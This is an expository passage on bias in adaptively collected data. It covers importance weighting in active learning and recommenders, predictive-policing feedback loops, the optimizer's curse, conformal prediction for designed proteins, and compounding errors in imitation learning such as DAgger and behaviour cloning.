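An active learner, which chooses the items it wants labelled, tends to pick hard ones, so their average loss usually overstates the loss on the whole pool. Simple inverse weights don't correct this when the learner never labels the same item twice, because each choice changes which items remain. Farquhar and colleagues derive weights that do. For the $m$-th of $M$ labels from a pool of $N$ items, the weight is

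$$v_m=1+\frac{N-M}{N-m}\left(\frac{1}{(N-m+1)\,q_m}-1\right),$$

where $q_m$ is the probability with which the learner picked that item from those remaining. If all the remaining items were equally likely, the weight is 1. With 100 labels from a pool of 1,000, a first item picked at ten times the equal rate has a weight of 0.19, and one picked at a tenth of that rate has a weight of 9.1. Every remaining item must have some chance of selection. A learner that always takes the top-ranked item can meet this condition by occasionally picking at random.

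Farquhar and colleagues also explain why this correction helps linear regression but can harm neural networks, even when it makes the estimated loss more accurate. A flexible model fits its own training examples too well, which makes its training loss too low, while choosing hard examples pushes that loss up. These two biases partly cancel, so correcting only one of them can make the final model worse. This problem doesn't arise when the labels are used only to test a finished model, and Farquhar and colleagues recommend using the weights in that case.

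Uneven sampling can be more accurate than equal sampling. In the lending example, suppose each draw picks the second group with probability 0.8 instead of 0.5. Each record from that group then has weight $0.5/0.8$ and contributes $0.625\times0.4=0.25$. Each record from the first group has weight $0.5/0.2$ and contributes $2.5\times0.1=0.25$. Every draw gives the exact answer because the sampling probabilities are proportional to the losses. Nobody knows the losses in advance, but we can try to predict where they will be large using a model.

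Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, use this idea to estimate population averages from a limited number of labels. A model $f$ predicts everyone's outcome, and the researcher collects the true outcome of a person with features $x$ with probability $\pi(x)$. The doubly robust estimate from $n$ people then has variance

$$\frac1n\left(\text{Var}(y)+\mathbb{E}\left[(y-f(x))^2\left(\frac1{\pi(x)}-1\right)\right]\right).$$

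The best labelling probability is proportional to the typical size of the model's error at $x$. Suppose the budget covers labelling 10 percent of people, and the model's typical error is 0.1 for half of them and 0.5 for the other half. The best rule labels 3.3 percent of the first half and 16.7 percent of the second. The table gives the expected value of $(y-f(x))^2/\pi(x)$, the only part of the variance that depends on the rule. The last column assumes that the model wrongly identifies which half is harder to predict.

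| Labelling rule | Model knows where it errs | Model has it backwards |
|---|---|---|
| Same probability for everyone | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Proportional to expected error | 0.9 | 3.8 |
| Halfway between the two | 1.0 | 1.9 |

A misjudged rule therefore loses much more accuracy than a good one gains, and mixing in some uniform sampling limits the damage. Zrnic and Candès do this by default. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (Li, Zrnic and Candès, 2025) uses estimates of the model's errors to choose the mixture. The result is at least as accurate as uniform sampling, given enough data and error estimates that converge to the truth. The paper also offers a more cautious version for when the error estimates may be wrong.

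In Zrnic and Candès's tests, active labelling needed over 85 percent fewer labels than a traditional survey to estimate approval of Joe Biden's messaging after the 2020 election. Most of this saving came from the predictions, since active labelling needed only about 25 percent fewer labels than uniform labelling that used the same predictions. The saving over uniform labelling was more than 60 percent on census data, where the aim was to relate age to income. When the survey model was trained on only ten examples and then kept fixed, active labelling needed more labels than uniform labelling. Retraining the model as labels arrived changed this to a saving of about 30 percent.

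*Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to averages over pairs or larger sets of cases, such as how often a sick patient's risk score exceeds a healthy patient's. Small propensities are a bigger problem for these averages. If a researcher labels two patients independently with probability 0.1 each, each patient alone has a weight of 10, but the pair has a weight of 100.

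### Recommendations with estimated propensities

People mostly rate films they chose to watch, and they tend to choose films they like, so a recommender system trained on those ratings has few low ratings to learn from. In *Recommendations as Treatments* (2016), Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues tested how much this distorts evaluation. They filled in every missing value in a set of film ratings, then revealed 5 percent of the ratings, making a four- or five-star rating 64 times as likely to appear as a one-star rating.

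One set of predictions wrongly gave five stars to some one-star films, and another wrongly gave five stars to the same number of four-star films. The true average errors were 0.102 and 0.026 stars. Estimates from the revealed ratings alone were 0.011 and 0.173, which made the worse predictions look far better. Inverse-propensity weighting recovered both true values.

Nobody knows the real propensities when users choose for themselves, so Schnabel and colleagues estimate them. One method compares the voluntary ratings with a small random sample:

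$$P(\text{rated}\mid r\text{ stars})=\frac{P(r\text{ stars}\mid\text{rated})\,P(\text{rated})}{P(r\text{ stars})}.$$

Suppose users rate 5 percent of all films, and one-star ratings make up 10 percent of their voluntary ratings but 50 percent of the random sample. The estimated propensity of a one-star rating is then $0.1\times0.05/0.5=0.01$. Another method uses recorded features to predict whether a user will rate an item. It needs no random sample, but it fails if unrecorded influences on that choice also affect the rating.

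On a Yahoo music dataset with over 300,000 voluntary ratings, weighting cut the mean squared error on randomly chosen songs from 1.891 to 0.989. In a simulated coat shop with 290 participants, it cut the error from 1.202 to 1.093. The improvement may have been larger for music partly because the researchers estimated those propensities with 5 percent of the random ratings, which the unweighted method didn't use. For the coats, they used only features of the shoppers and the items.

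Propensities don't have to be exact to be useful, and overstating the smallest ones can even reduce error. In the lending example where the true propensity is 0.01, suppose the lender uses 0.02. This halves the weights and lowers the average estimate from 0.25 to 0.15. With 1,000 applicants per group, the typical error, counting both bias and noise, rises from 0.063 to 0.105. With only 100 per group, it falls from 0.20 to 0.14, because the reduction in noise outweighs the bias.

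### Patrols that follow their own records

Some predictive policing systems send officers where past records show the most crime, then add whatever the officers find to those records. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn of coloured balls. Each ball represents a recorded incident, and its colour shows whether the incident was in area A or area B. Every day, the department draws a ball at random, sends its one officer to the matching area and returns the ball to the urn. If the officer finds a crime, the department adds another ball of the same colour.

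If the two areas have equal crime rates, the long-run split of patrols depends on the starting records and on chance. Starting from one ball of each colour, every split is equally likely. If an officer finds crime on 10 percent of visits to A and 11 percent of visits to B, the share of patrols going to B approaches 100 percent, although a split in proportion to crime would send 48 percent to A and 52 percent to B. The approach can be extremely slow. By a rough calculation, halving the ratio of A's records to B's takes about 2,000 times as many records, so the starting records could matter more than the difference in crime for a long time.

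The urn goes wrong because it counts patrol frequency as if it were crime. If $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the current shares of patrols and $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$ are the crime rates, the chance of a new record is $s_A\lambda_A$ for A and $s_B\lambda_B$ for B. Ensign and colleagues' correction discards a new record from an area with probability equal to that area's share of patrols. An area with 90 percent of patrols loses 90 percent of its new records. The chances of adding a ball become

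$$s_A\lambda_A\,s_B\quad\text{and}\quad s_B\lambda_B\,s_A,$$

whose ratio is $\lambda_A/\lambda_B$. Keeping records at random in this way has the same average effect as inverse-propensity weighting, although it wastes data.

They simulated two areas of Oakland, using estimates of drug use as the true crime rates. Assigning patrols in proportion to those rates would send 56.7 percent of officers to the first area. The uncorrected urn model moved towards sending all of them there, while the corrected one settled near the right share. Including crimes that residents reported reduced the error but didn't remove it. In simulations of PredPol, a commercial policing program, patrol shares varied greatly between runs. Filtering the program's inputs brought the shares close to the right level on average, though they remained noisy.

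These results assume that officers and residents record crime at its true rate in both areas. If officers are more likely to record an offence in one area than in the other, the correction removes the effect of patrol frequency but leaves that difference in the data.

### What the weights require

Weighting is easiest when the policy makes some choices at random and logs their probabilities at the time. It can't correct the data of a lender with a strict cutoff, because given the history, each applicant's probability of acceptance is either 0 or 1. A standard upper confidence bound (UCB) rule has the same problem. Hadad and colleagues mention a workaround that estimates propensities from how often the rule picked each option in the past, but it doesn't guarantee valid confidence intervals.

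When the designer controls data collection, choosing at random can make weights unnecessary. In *Same Signal, Opposite Meaning*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) train a gate that decides when a language-model agent should spend extra computation on a step. Many gates trigger when the model is uncertain. But on a fact-checking task, greater uncertainty went with less benefit from extra computation for one language model and more for another. A gate trained only on uncertain steps could easily miss this reversal. They therefore collect training data by flipping a coin at each step, so every step the agent reaches has the same probability of being collected.

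Even with known, positive propensities, the weights may be too uneven to be useful. A common check is the effective sample size, $(\sum w_i)^2/\sum w_i^2$, which estimates how many equally weighted records would be as informative. In the lending example, a propensity of 0.1 gives 1,100 expected records and an effective sample size of about 360. A propensity of 0.01 gives 1,010 expected records but an effective sample size of only about 40. Raising that propensity to 0.02 would add just ten expected records but nearly double the effective sample size to 78.

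## Why predictions fail on the inputs a model selects

Reweighting can correct a model's average error over a population, but a protein engineer often needs a reliable prediction for the one protein that a model ranked first out of thousands. People who use models to search for molecules, materials or robot plans have the same need. The prediction for the top-ranked candidate is usually too high, partly because choosing the highest prediction favors candidates that the model happens to overestimate, and partly because the search tends to move away from the training data.

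### Luck at the top of the ranking

Suppose every candidate is truly worth 0, and each prediction has an independent random error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. No single prediction is biased. But the highest of $n$ predictions is below $v$ only if all $n$ of them are, which has probability

$$P(\text{highest prediction}\le v)=\Phi(v)^n.$$

This probability reaches one half at about $v=1.5$ for 10 candidates, 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives exact values and approximations for the average highest prediction, which are close to these three numbers. An engineer who screens 1,000 such proteins therefore expects a value of about 3.2 and gets 0.

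James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) gives a short proof that also covers candidates with unequal true values. Let A be the candidate with the highest prediction and B the one with the highest true value. A's prediction is at least as high as B's, and A's true value is at most B's, so A's prediction exceeds its true value by at least as much as B's does. B's prediction equals its true value on average, because B is the best candidate whatever the predictions are. A's prediction is therefore at least as high as its true value on average.

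The effect is smaller when the candidates differ more. In Smith and Winkler's example with three candidates of equal true value, the winner's prediction is too high by 0.85 on average. If the true values are 1 apart, this falls to 0.22, and if they are 2 apart, to 0.05. Errors that all candidates share don't add to the effect, since they don't change the ranking. Most averages in adaptive trials came out too low, but here the bias is upward because nobody measures the winner again before relying on its prediction.

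Selecting the candidate with the highest prediction can still be worthwhile. If the true values also vary with a standard deviation of 1, the highest of 1,000 predictions averages about 4.6, and that candidate's true value averages about 2.3. Halving every prediction would make the selected candidate's prediction right on average. Smith and Winkler show that Bayesian estimates, which shrink predictions in this way, remove the expected disappointment. But to shrink them by the right amount, the engineer has to know how large the errors are, including for candidates unlike any in the training data.

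### Searches that leave the data behind

A model's errors are usually largest on the inputs it selects. *WingBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that search for better wing designs, notes that its predictive model's error variance is greatest away from the training data, where optimisation leads the search.

Suppose a pool contains 990 familiar candidates, with a prediction error of 0.3, and 10 unfamiliar ones, with an error of 1. The true value of every candidate is 0. The highest prediction averages about 1.0 among the familiar candidates and 1.5 among the unfamiliar ones. The unfamiliar candidates make up 1 percent of the pool, but one of them has the highest prediction more than 80 percent of the time.

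A search can also fail in this way without any random error. Suppose a dose $x$ of fertiliser raises a crop's yield by $4x-x^2$, and a farmer has tried doses spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best straight line through the results is $3x+\tfrac16$, which explains 99 percent of their variation. If the farmer uses this line to choose the best dose between 0 and 4, the choice will be 4, where the predicted gain is 12.2 but the actual gain is 0. The best dose is 2, with a gain of 4.

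### Why a good test score gives no warning

A held-out test measures the average error on cases like the training data. The fertiliser line would pass, because the test would contain only doses between 0 and 1. In the pool of 1,000 candidates, the typical error on a randomly chosen candidate is 0.31, but the winner's prediction is too high by about 1.6 on average.

Ma and Zhao (2026) prove in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* that a model can explain almost all the variation in outcomes and still pick the worst candidate. They also show why random checks are a poor safeguard. If a model greatly overrates one candidate in 1,000, a random test of 100 candidates has a 90 percent chance of including no overrated ones. But a search through 1,000 candidates has a 63 percent chance of including at least one, and the model will pick it if the overrating is large enough.

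Ma and Zhao recommend testing the selection process itself. In each round of their audit, the model picks a winner from a new pool, and the researcher measures both that winner and one fresh candidate. The audit records how often the fresh candidate is clearly better. They tried this on 432 fitted models in design tasks where they knew the true value of every candidate, including 15,625 neural-network designs. With 120 rounds, the audit's rank correlation with actual search performance ranged from 0.80 to 0.94 across tasks. The correlation for $R^2$, the usual measure of fit, was as low as 0.33. An audit applies only to the model it tested, so a retrained model needs a new audit.

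*Learning-Augmented Optimization for Strategic Two-Echelon Spare Parts Network Design* (2026) reports an example from logistics in which the average prediction of five neural networks overrated 63 percent of the candidates in the top 20 percent and 78 percent of those in the top 5 percent. In the top 5 percent, predictions were 9.8 percent too high on average. Using a low quantile of the five predictions instead of their mean reduced the share of overrated candidates from 78 to 24 percent, but this cautious method underrates most of the same candidates.

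Checking the first model's choice with a second model fitted to separate data doesn't fully solve the problem either. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) finds that this can still produce false gains unless the models have the correct form and are fitted without regularisation, a penalty that pulls estimates towards simpler answers. In the fertiliser example, lines fitted to two separate halves of the data would both predict a gain of about 12 at a dose of 4.

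### Feedback covariate shift

Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, describe the situation in three steps:

1. The training inputs come independently from one fixed distribution, and each outcome depends on its input.
2. The training data determine a new distribution of inputs, usually through a fitted model and a search procedure.
3. The test input comes from this new distribution, and its outcome depends on it in the same way as before.

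When the distribution of test inputs depends on the training data, the problem is called feedback covariate shift. In ordinary covariate shift, the test inputs also have a different distribution from the training inputs, but that distribution doesn't depend on the training data. For example, a hospital might train a model on younger patients and use it on older ones. Errors in the training records wouldn't change which older patients the model is used on.

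A protein designed using a model is not independent of the model's training data, because errors in that data influence which predictions the engineer relies on. If measurement noise makes one training protein look unusually bright, the model will overrate similar proteins, and the search will favour them. Another set of measurements of the same proteins could have led the search elsewhere. The same dependence occurs in active learning and in Bayesian optimisation, which chooses experiments using a model's predictions and their uncertainty.

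### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to calculate a range for a new outcome. In its simplest form, an engineer fits a model to one set of proteins, then measures its absolute errors on 99 others. If a new protein comes from the same distribution as those 99, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors, so it has a 90 percent chance of being among the 90 smallest. The engineer takes the 90th smallest of the 99 known errors, say 0.4, and reports the prediction plus or minus 0.4.

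This works for any model, although a poor one gives wide ranges. It requires exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the cases is equally probable, but it doesn't require a large sample or errors that follow a bell curve.

Under ordinary covariate shift, the new case is no longer exchangeable with the others. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, correct this by weighting the errors. If $w(x)$ is the probability density of input $x$ in the new distribution divided by its density in the old one, each known error counts for a share

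$$p_i=\frac{w(x_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}w(x_j)+w(x_{\text{new}})}.$$

The new case also has a share, but its error is unknown, so the method treats it as infinite. For a 90 percent range, the engineer starts at the smallest error and goes up the list until the shares add up to 0.9. With 99 known cases whose weights average 1, the known cases' shares can't reach 0.9 if the new case has a weight above 11, because its own share then exceeds 10 percent. The range is then infinite, which means the data can't support a 90 percent guarantee for that case.

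Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections. Ordinary prediction ranges, meant to contain 90 percent of outcomes, contained 90.2 percent when the test cases resembled the rest of the data, but only 82.2 percent when the researchers shifted the test inputs. Adding the weights raised the 82.2 percent to 90.8 percent.

### Weights for designed inputs

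Under feedback covariate shift, the new distribution would have been different if the training data had been different, so one fixed set of weights is not enough. Fannjiang and colleagues' method considers each possible outcome $y$ for the designed protein $x$ in turn:

1. Add $(x,y)$ to the data, as if $y$ were the measured outcome.
2. Take out one of the original training proteins, refit the model to everything else, and record its error on the protein left out.
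3. Calculate how likely the design procedure, using the refitted model, would have been to choose that protein.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every training protein, and do the same for the designed protein with the model fitted to the original data.
5. Keep $y$ in the range if the designed protein's error is no larger than the weighted 90th percentile of all the errors.

The weights in step 5 are the probabilities of being designed, divided by the probabilities under the original training distribution. For training protein $i$,

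$$w_i^{y}\;\propto\;\frac{\tilde p\big(x_i\mid \text{data without case } i,\text{ plus }(x,y)\big)}{p(x_i)}.$$

The weight therefore depends on the dataset and on the candidate outcome $y$. For example, suppose the procedure chooses proteins with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda\times\text{prediction}}$. If a higher value of $y$ raises the refitted model's prediction for protein $i$ by 0.2, this exponential grows by a factor of about 1.5 when $\lambda=2$ and 3.3 when $\lambda=6$, before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1.

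This can take a lot of computing. With 384 training proteins and 111 possible outcomes, it would mean fitting over 42,000 models. For some methods, including ridge regression, each prediction is a linear function of $y$, so 385 fits are enough. If there is plenty of data, an engineer can instead set some proteins aside before fitting the model. Once the model is fixed, those proteins are independent of the designed one, so the ordinary covariate-shift weights are valid.

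Fannjiang and colleagues prove that the resulting set of outcomes, $C(x)$, satisfies

$$P\big(y_{\text{new}}\in C(x_{\text{new}})\big)\ge 1-\alpha$$

for any kind of model and any number of training cases, with $\alpha=0.1$ for a 90 percent guarantee. As in reweighting, the design procedure must never choose an input that had no chance of appearing in the training data.

The guarantee is an average over repetitions of the whole process, from collecting the training data to measuring the designed protein. A 90 percent guarantee would hold if the ranges were right for 95 percent of the less promising four-fifths of designs and only 70 percent of the most promising fifth, since $0.8\times0.95+0.2\times0.7=0.9$. The guarantee also requires knowing the probability densities of both the training inputs and the designed inputs. Protein engineers often know these because they generate training sequences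 by random mutation and choose the design procedure themselves. If they have to estimate the densities, the guarantee is no longer exact.

The method needs some randomness in the design procedure to give informative ranges. If the procedure always chose the top-ranked protein, nearly every training protein would have a weight of zero, because it wouldn't have ranked first, and the range would usually be infinite.

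### Experiments on protein design

Fannjiang and colleagues first used data on two fluorescent proteins that differ at 13 positions. Earlier researchers had measured all $2^{13}=8{,}192$ combinations, so the team knew the true brightness of any design. In each trial, the team fitted a ridge regression to 96, 192 or 384 randomly chosen proteins, then drew one new protein using the exponential rule, with $\lambda$ between 0 and 6. They ran 2,000 trials for each setting.

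For blue fluorescence, the 90 percent ranges contained the true value about as often as intended, and at most 92.4 percent of the time. At $\lambda=0$, which amounts to random choice, most of the chosen proteins had a brightness below 0.5. At $\lambda=4$ and above, many reached about 1.5. But the ranges widened as $\lambda$ increased, and with 96 training proteins and $\lambda=4$, many ranges included every brightness in the dataset.

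The ranges were more useful for deciding how far to search. For red fluorescence, average predicted brightness kept rising with $\lambda$, but above $\lambda=2$ a design's whole range became less likely to lie above the brightness of an existing parent protein. For blue fluorescence, that probability kept rising up to $\lambda=6$.

Ordinary covariate-shift weights have no guarantee in this experiment, but they often gave ranges that were wider than necessary rather than ranges that missed the true value too often. The feedback weights therefore helped mainly by making the ranges narrower. The two sets of weights differed less with more training data or less aggressive design, because replacing one training case then had less effect on which proteins the procedure was likely to select.

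A second experiment used over 8.5 million variants of the protein shell of a gene therapy virus to look for ones that could package genetic material. Fannjiang and colleagues trained a neural network, set aside 10,000 cases for the ranges, and tried values of $\lambda$ from 1 to 7. Coverage stayed very close to 90 percent at all of these values. Almost no ranges were infinite up to $\lambda=4$, but more than 17 percent were at $\lambda=7$. *Generalized Conformal Predictive Systems Under Distributional Shifts* (2026) repeated this design task with methods that predict a whole distribution of outcomes. Without weights, these methods' ranges missed too often, and weighting brought coverage back to about 90 percent.

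### Several rounds of design

Laboratories usually measure the designed proteins, add the results to the training data and design again. In *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024) extend the conformal method to these repeated rounds. They calculate how probable each ordering of the cases would have been, then weight each case by the probability of the orderings that put it last. Outcomes depend on inputs in the same way in every round, so the outcome probabilities cancel, and the weights depend only on how likely the acquisition policy was to choose each input.

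The number of orderings soon becomes unmanageable. Starting from 32 proteins, exact weights for the fifth design involve about 52 million terms. Prinster and colleagues approximate the weights using only the policy's most recent choices. Using the last two reduces the number of terms to about 1,300. This approximation has no exact guarantee, but it kept coverage at or above the target for five rounds of design on both fluorescence datasets. Coverage fell below the target at some point with both ordinary ranges and the one-round method. With a neural network, using the last three or four choices maintained coverage over ten rounds, although some ranges were infinite. In separate tests of active learning, the method maintained coverage over 70 rounds.

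Choosing a design procedure because its ranges look good creates another selection problem. Fannjiang and colleagues suggest using the ranges to choose $\lambda$, but Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, point out that this invalidates the coverage guarantee. Their solution starts with a policy whose risk is already acceptable and limits how far a new policy can depart from it. If $\pi_0$ is the safe policy and $\pi_t$ the optimised one, the new policy chooses action $a$ with probability proportional to

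$$\min\big(\pi_t(a),\;\beta\,\pi_0(a)\big).$$

Suppose the safe policy proposes a sequence 1 percent of the time and the optimised policy proposes it 20 percent of the time. With $\beta=5$, the method caps that 20 percent at 5 percent before rescaling. It raises $\beta$ from a safe starting value and stops before the risk estimated from weighted past results exceeds the user's limit. The guarantee accounts for the choice of $\beta$, so the method can control the risk of the policy it selects. The bound applies only on average and includes a small allowance for how much the choice depends on any single past result.

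In a synthetic sequence-design test, the share of infeasible proposals soon rose above 80 percent without this control. Moderate limits still allowed more than 60 percent to be infeasible, but they led to slightly better sequences than no limit, probably because they wasted fewer evaluations.

### Which new data help a planner

Wider ranges show where a model is unreliable, but improving it there takes new data. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues, 2026) compares ways to collect those data for world models, which predict what will happen after an action. The paper's models generate a video for each possible action, and a planner favours the actions whose videos show the best results.

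Their main test is a simulated task in which a robot pushes a block towards a target. In the hardest version, only 0.5 percent of the training clips depart from a default action, so the data contain very little about the other actions the planner may need. The researchers scale regret so that the best available action scores 0 and a random action scores 1 on average. The original model scored 0.73. They then added 300 clips, chosen by different rules, and retrained it:

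| Rule for collecting new clips | Regret after retraining |
|---|---|
| Actions with too few clips in the existing data | 0.29 |
| All actions equally | 0.31 |
| The model's favourite action in each scene | 0.34 |
| Actions about which the model is most uncertain | 0.38 |
| More clips from the original policy | 0.38 |

The best rule sets a minimum share for each action and collects clips in proportion to the shortfall. For example, with 10,000 clips of similar scenes and a minimum share of 0.5 percent, an action with 10 clips has a shortfall of 40. This rule doesn't depend on the model's estimate of its uncertainty, which can be low even for actions it has hardly seen. Collecting clips of the actions the model rates highest reveals little about those it underrates, as with greedy lending.

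Collecting all actions equally did almost as well because nearly every action lacked data. It would waste more clips if only a few did.

In the hardest version of the task, more computation hardly helped without new data. Increasing the number of candidate actions from 16 to 128 changed the standard model's regret from 0.75 to 0.77. When 5 percent of clips departed from the default, the same increase reduced regret from 0.45 to 0.30. Reweighting the training data also made almost no difference in the hardest version, though it helped in two of the researchers' other tests with equally scarce data.

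Decisions with more realistic videos were not better either. Across the three versions, the 22 percent of decisions with the best scores on a standard measure of video quality had an average regret of 0.49, compared with 0.26 for the rest. Kim and colleagues' own test compares the planner's predicted advantage over each fixed action with an allowance for model error and missing data. The 22 percent of decisions that passed this test had an average regret of 0.06, compared with 0.38 for the rest.

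The comparison of collection rules comes mainly from one simulated task and a small model, but collecting data where they were missing also reduced regret in the researchers' other tests, except in a control task with no missing data. The researchers also compared two ways of dividing new clips among the three versions of the block-pushing task. Prioritizing versions where the planner's test results were weakest took 600 clips to reach a regret of 0.13, while dividing the clips equally took 900.

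## How small errors compound when predictions steer later inputs

A robot that steers by a model's predictions acts on each one without checking it first, unlike a laboratory, which measures each designed protein before relying on it. Each action moves the robot, and its new position determines the model's next input, so one error can change all the later inputs.

Imitation learning trains a model to act by copying an expert. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, is ordinary supervised learning. For example, a carmaker might record a good driver, pair each camera image with the driver's steering angle, and fit a model that predicts the angle from the image. The training images all come from the expert's driving, but the model will be used on images produced by its own driving. If the car drifts towards the kerb, the camera shows views that a good driver rarely has, so the training data contain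 few examples of how to steer back.

### Two factors of T

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) states the standard bound on this problem, which Ross and Bagnell had published a year earlier. A task has $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. The cloned policy disagrees with the expert with probability $\varepsilon$, averaged over the situations the expert reaches. Using the clone instead of the expert then adds at most $T^2\varepsilon$ to the total cost.

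The bound follows from three facts:

1. Until its first disagreement, the clone is in situations that the expert would also have reached, so the error rate $\varepsilon$ applies.
2. The chance of at least one disagreement in $T$ steps is at most the sum of the chances at each step, which is $T\varepsilon$.
3. After a disagreement, the clone may be in unfamiliar situations and could pay the full cost of 1 at every remaining step, or at most $T$ in total.

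Multiplying $T\varepsilon$ by $T$ gives the bound. If the task becomes twice as long and $\varepsilon$ stays the same, the bound quadruples.

Ross and colleagues also cite a 2006 example by Matti Kääriäinen, in which a program predicts each symbol of a sequence from the one before. Suppose the program has to alternate between 0 and 1. It reads the last symbol and writes the other one, with a 1 percent chance of error each time. If a tester always supplies the correct previous symbol, the program makes one mistake per 100 symbols on average.

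When the program reads its own output, an error puts it out of phase, and every later symbol is wrong until a second error puts it back. Symbol $t$ is therefore wrong if the number of errors so far is odd, which has probability $\tfrac12\big(1-(1-2\varepsilon)^t\big)$. Adding this up over $T$ symbols gives Kääriäinen's formula for the expected number of mistakes:

$$\frac T2-\frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^{T+1}}{4\varepsilon}+\frac12 .$$

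For $T=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the program makes 28.7 mistakes on average instead of 1. At the hundredth symbol, it has a 43 percent chance of being wrong. Cutting the error rate to 0.1 percent lowers the expected number of mistakes to 4.7, which is still 47 times what one would expect from the test error rate.

### Labels for the learner's own situations

Ross and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It works as follows:

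1. Record the expert doing the task, and fit a first policy to the recordings.
2. Run the current policy and save every situation it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what the right action would have been in each of those situations.
4. Add these labelled situations to all the earlier data.
5. Fit a new policy to the whole collection, and return to step 2.
6. After $N$ rounds, keep the policy that does best in validation.

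The learner's actions determine which situations enter the data, and the expert labels all of them. If the learner drives towards the edge of a road, the next training set includes views of the edge, labelled with the steering that would bring the car back. In early rounds, the expert can take control for a random share of the steps, which keeps a poor first policy from filling the data with irrelevant situations.

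The proof that this works treats the rounds as a repeated prediction game. Let $\ell_i(\pi)$ be the error of policy $\pi$ in the situations that round $i$'s policy, $\pi_i$, reached. The learner has to choose $\pi_i$ before it knows what those situations will be. Some learning rules still guarantee that

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\pi_i)\;\le\;\varepsilon_N+\gamma_N ,$$

where $\varepsilon_N$ is the error of the single policy that does best on all rounds together, and $\gamma_N$ is the average regret relative to that policy. For suitable loss functions, refitting to all past data is such a rule, and $\gamma_N$ approaches zero as the rounds add up. Each term on the left is a policy's error in the situations it creates for itself. At least one policy must do no worse than the average, so DAgger produces a policy with an error of at most $\varepsilon_N+\gamma_N$ in its own situations.

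How much these remaining errors cost depends on whether the expert could recover from them. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Starting with the expert in control for the whole task, replace its steps with the learner's one at a time. Each replacement adds at most $u$ times the learner's chance of disagreeing at that step, so all $T$ replacements add at most

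$$u\,T\,\varepsilon .$$

With 100 steps and an error rate of 1 percent, the bound $uT\varepsilon$ is 3 if a mistake adds at most 3 to the total loss when the expert takes over afterward. If a mistake sends the car over a cliff, $u$ can be close to 100, and the bound is no better than $T^2\varepsilon$. In the alternating sequence, $u$ is 1 if the expert knows each symbol's position, because it can write the correct symbol at the next step. A program would have to read the position as well as the last symbol to reach a 1 percent error rate on its own sequences, or one mistake per 100 symbols.

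DAgger's guarantee also requires $\varepsilon_N$ to be small, which means some policy available to the learner must do well across the situations from all the rounds.

### Karts, obstacles and cliffs

Ross and colleagues first tested DAgger in the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track with no barriers. A linear model steered the kart using a 25-by-19-pixel version of the screen, and a human player supplied the correct steering. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 labelled images. Behaviour cloning did not improve with more laps, because the player's laps were nearly identical and showed few recoveries from mistakes. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off the track after 5 rounds and never did after 15. With an earlier iterative method, it still fell off about twice per lap after 20 rounds.

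In Super Mario Bros., the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles. The expert, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching them, so its demonstrations never showed how to get past an obstacle when right beside it. When DAgger's policies got stuck, the expert labeled those positions with the action it would take, and the policies learned to jump free. They covered an average distance of about 3,000 on stages roughly 4,200 to 4,300 long.

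The gain was smaller in a handwriting task, where the model identified each letter from its image and its own guess at the previous letter. Accuracy was 82 percent without the previous letter, 83.6 percent when training supplied the correct previous letter, and 85.5 percent with DAgger. Ross and colleagues note that the previous prediction is only a small part of the input, so errors compound little.

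DAgger treats every disagreement with the expert as equally bad. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, point out that this could teach a car to drive off a cliff. Once the car is in the air, the expert steers straight ahead, which is easy to imitate, so the policy's error rate is low. Their alternative, AggreVaTe, interrupts the learner at a random step, tries some action, hands control to the expert and records the total cost from then on. The learner then chooses actions with low recorded costs. This method can also fail if the expert is much more skilled than the learner. An expert may safely take a short road between two cliffs, so that road gets a low recorded cost even though the learner can't stay on it.

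### When longer tasks are no harder to copy

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) show in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the $T^2\varepsilon$ bound doesn't imply that behaviour cloning needs far more data for long tasks, although researchers widely thought it did for more than a decade. Their analysis measures how often a policy departs from the expert at any point in a demonstration, instead of counting errors step by step.

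Suppose the expert always takes the same action in the same situation, and the learner has 1,000 candidate policies, one of which is the expert's. The learner discards every candidate that disagrees with any recorded action. A candidate that would deviate from the expert in a fraction $p$ of runs survives $n$ demonstrations with probability $(1-p)^n$. With 100 demonstrations, the chance that any candidate with $p$ above 10 percent survives is less than 3 percent. This bound holds whether each demonstration has 50 steps or 5,000.

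In general, if the total reward for a task is at most $R$ and the learner has $|\Pi|$ candidates, the expected loss compared with the expert is of order

$$\frac{R\,\log|\Pi|}{n}.$$

If the maximum total reward $R$ is fixed, the loss does not depend on the task's length $T$. If every step can earn a reward of 1, then $R=T$ and the loss grows in proportion to $T$, a rate that earlier theory guaranteed only for methods like DAgger.

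This is compatible with the older bound because $\varepsilon$ also depends on the length of the task. If the surviving policy disagrees with the expert once in 10 percent of runs, its error rate per step is 0.1 percent for a 100-step task and 0.01 percent for a 1,000-step task. The bound $T^2\varepsilon$ is then 10 for the shorter task and 100 for the longer one, so it grows tenfold when the length does. Longer demonstrations contain more information, which offsets one of the two factors of $T$.

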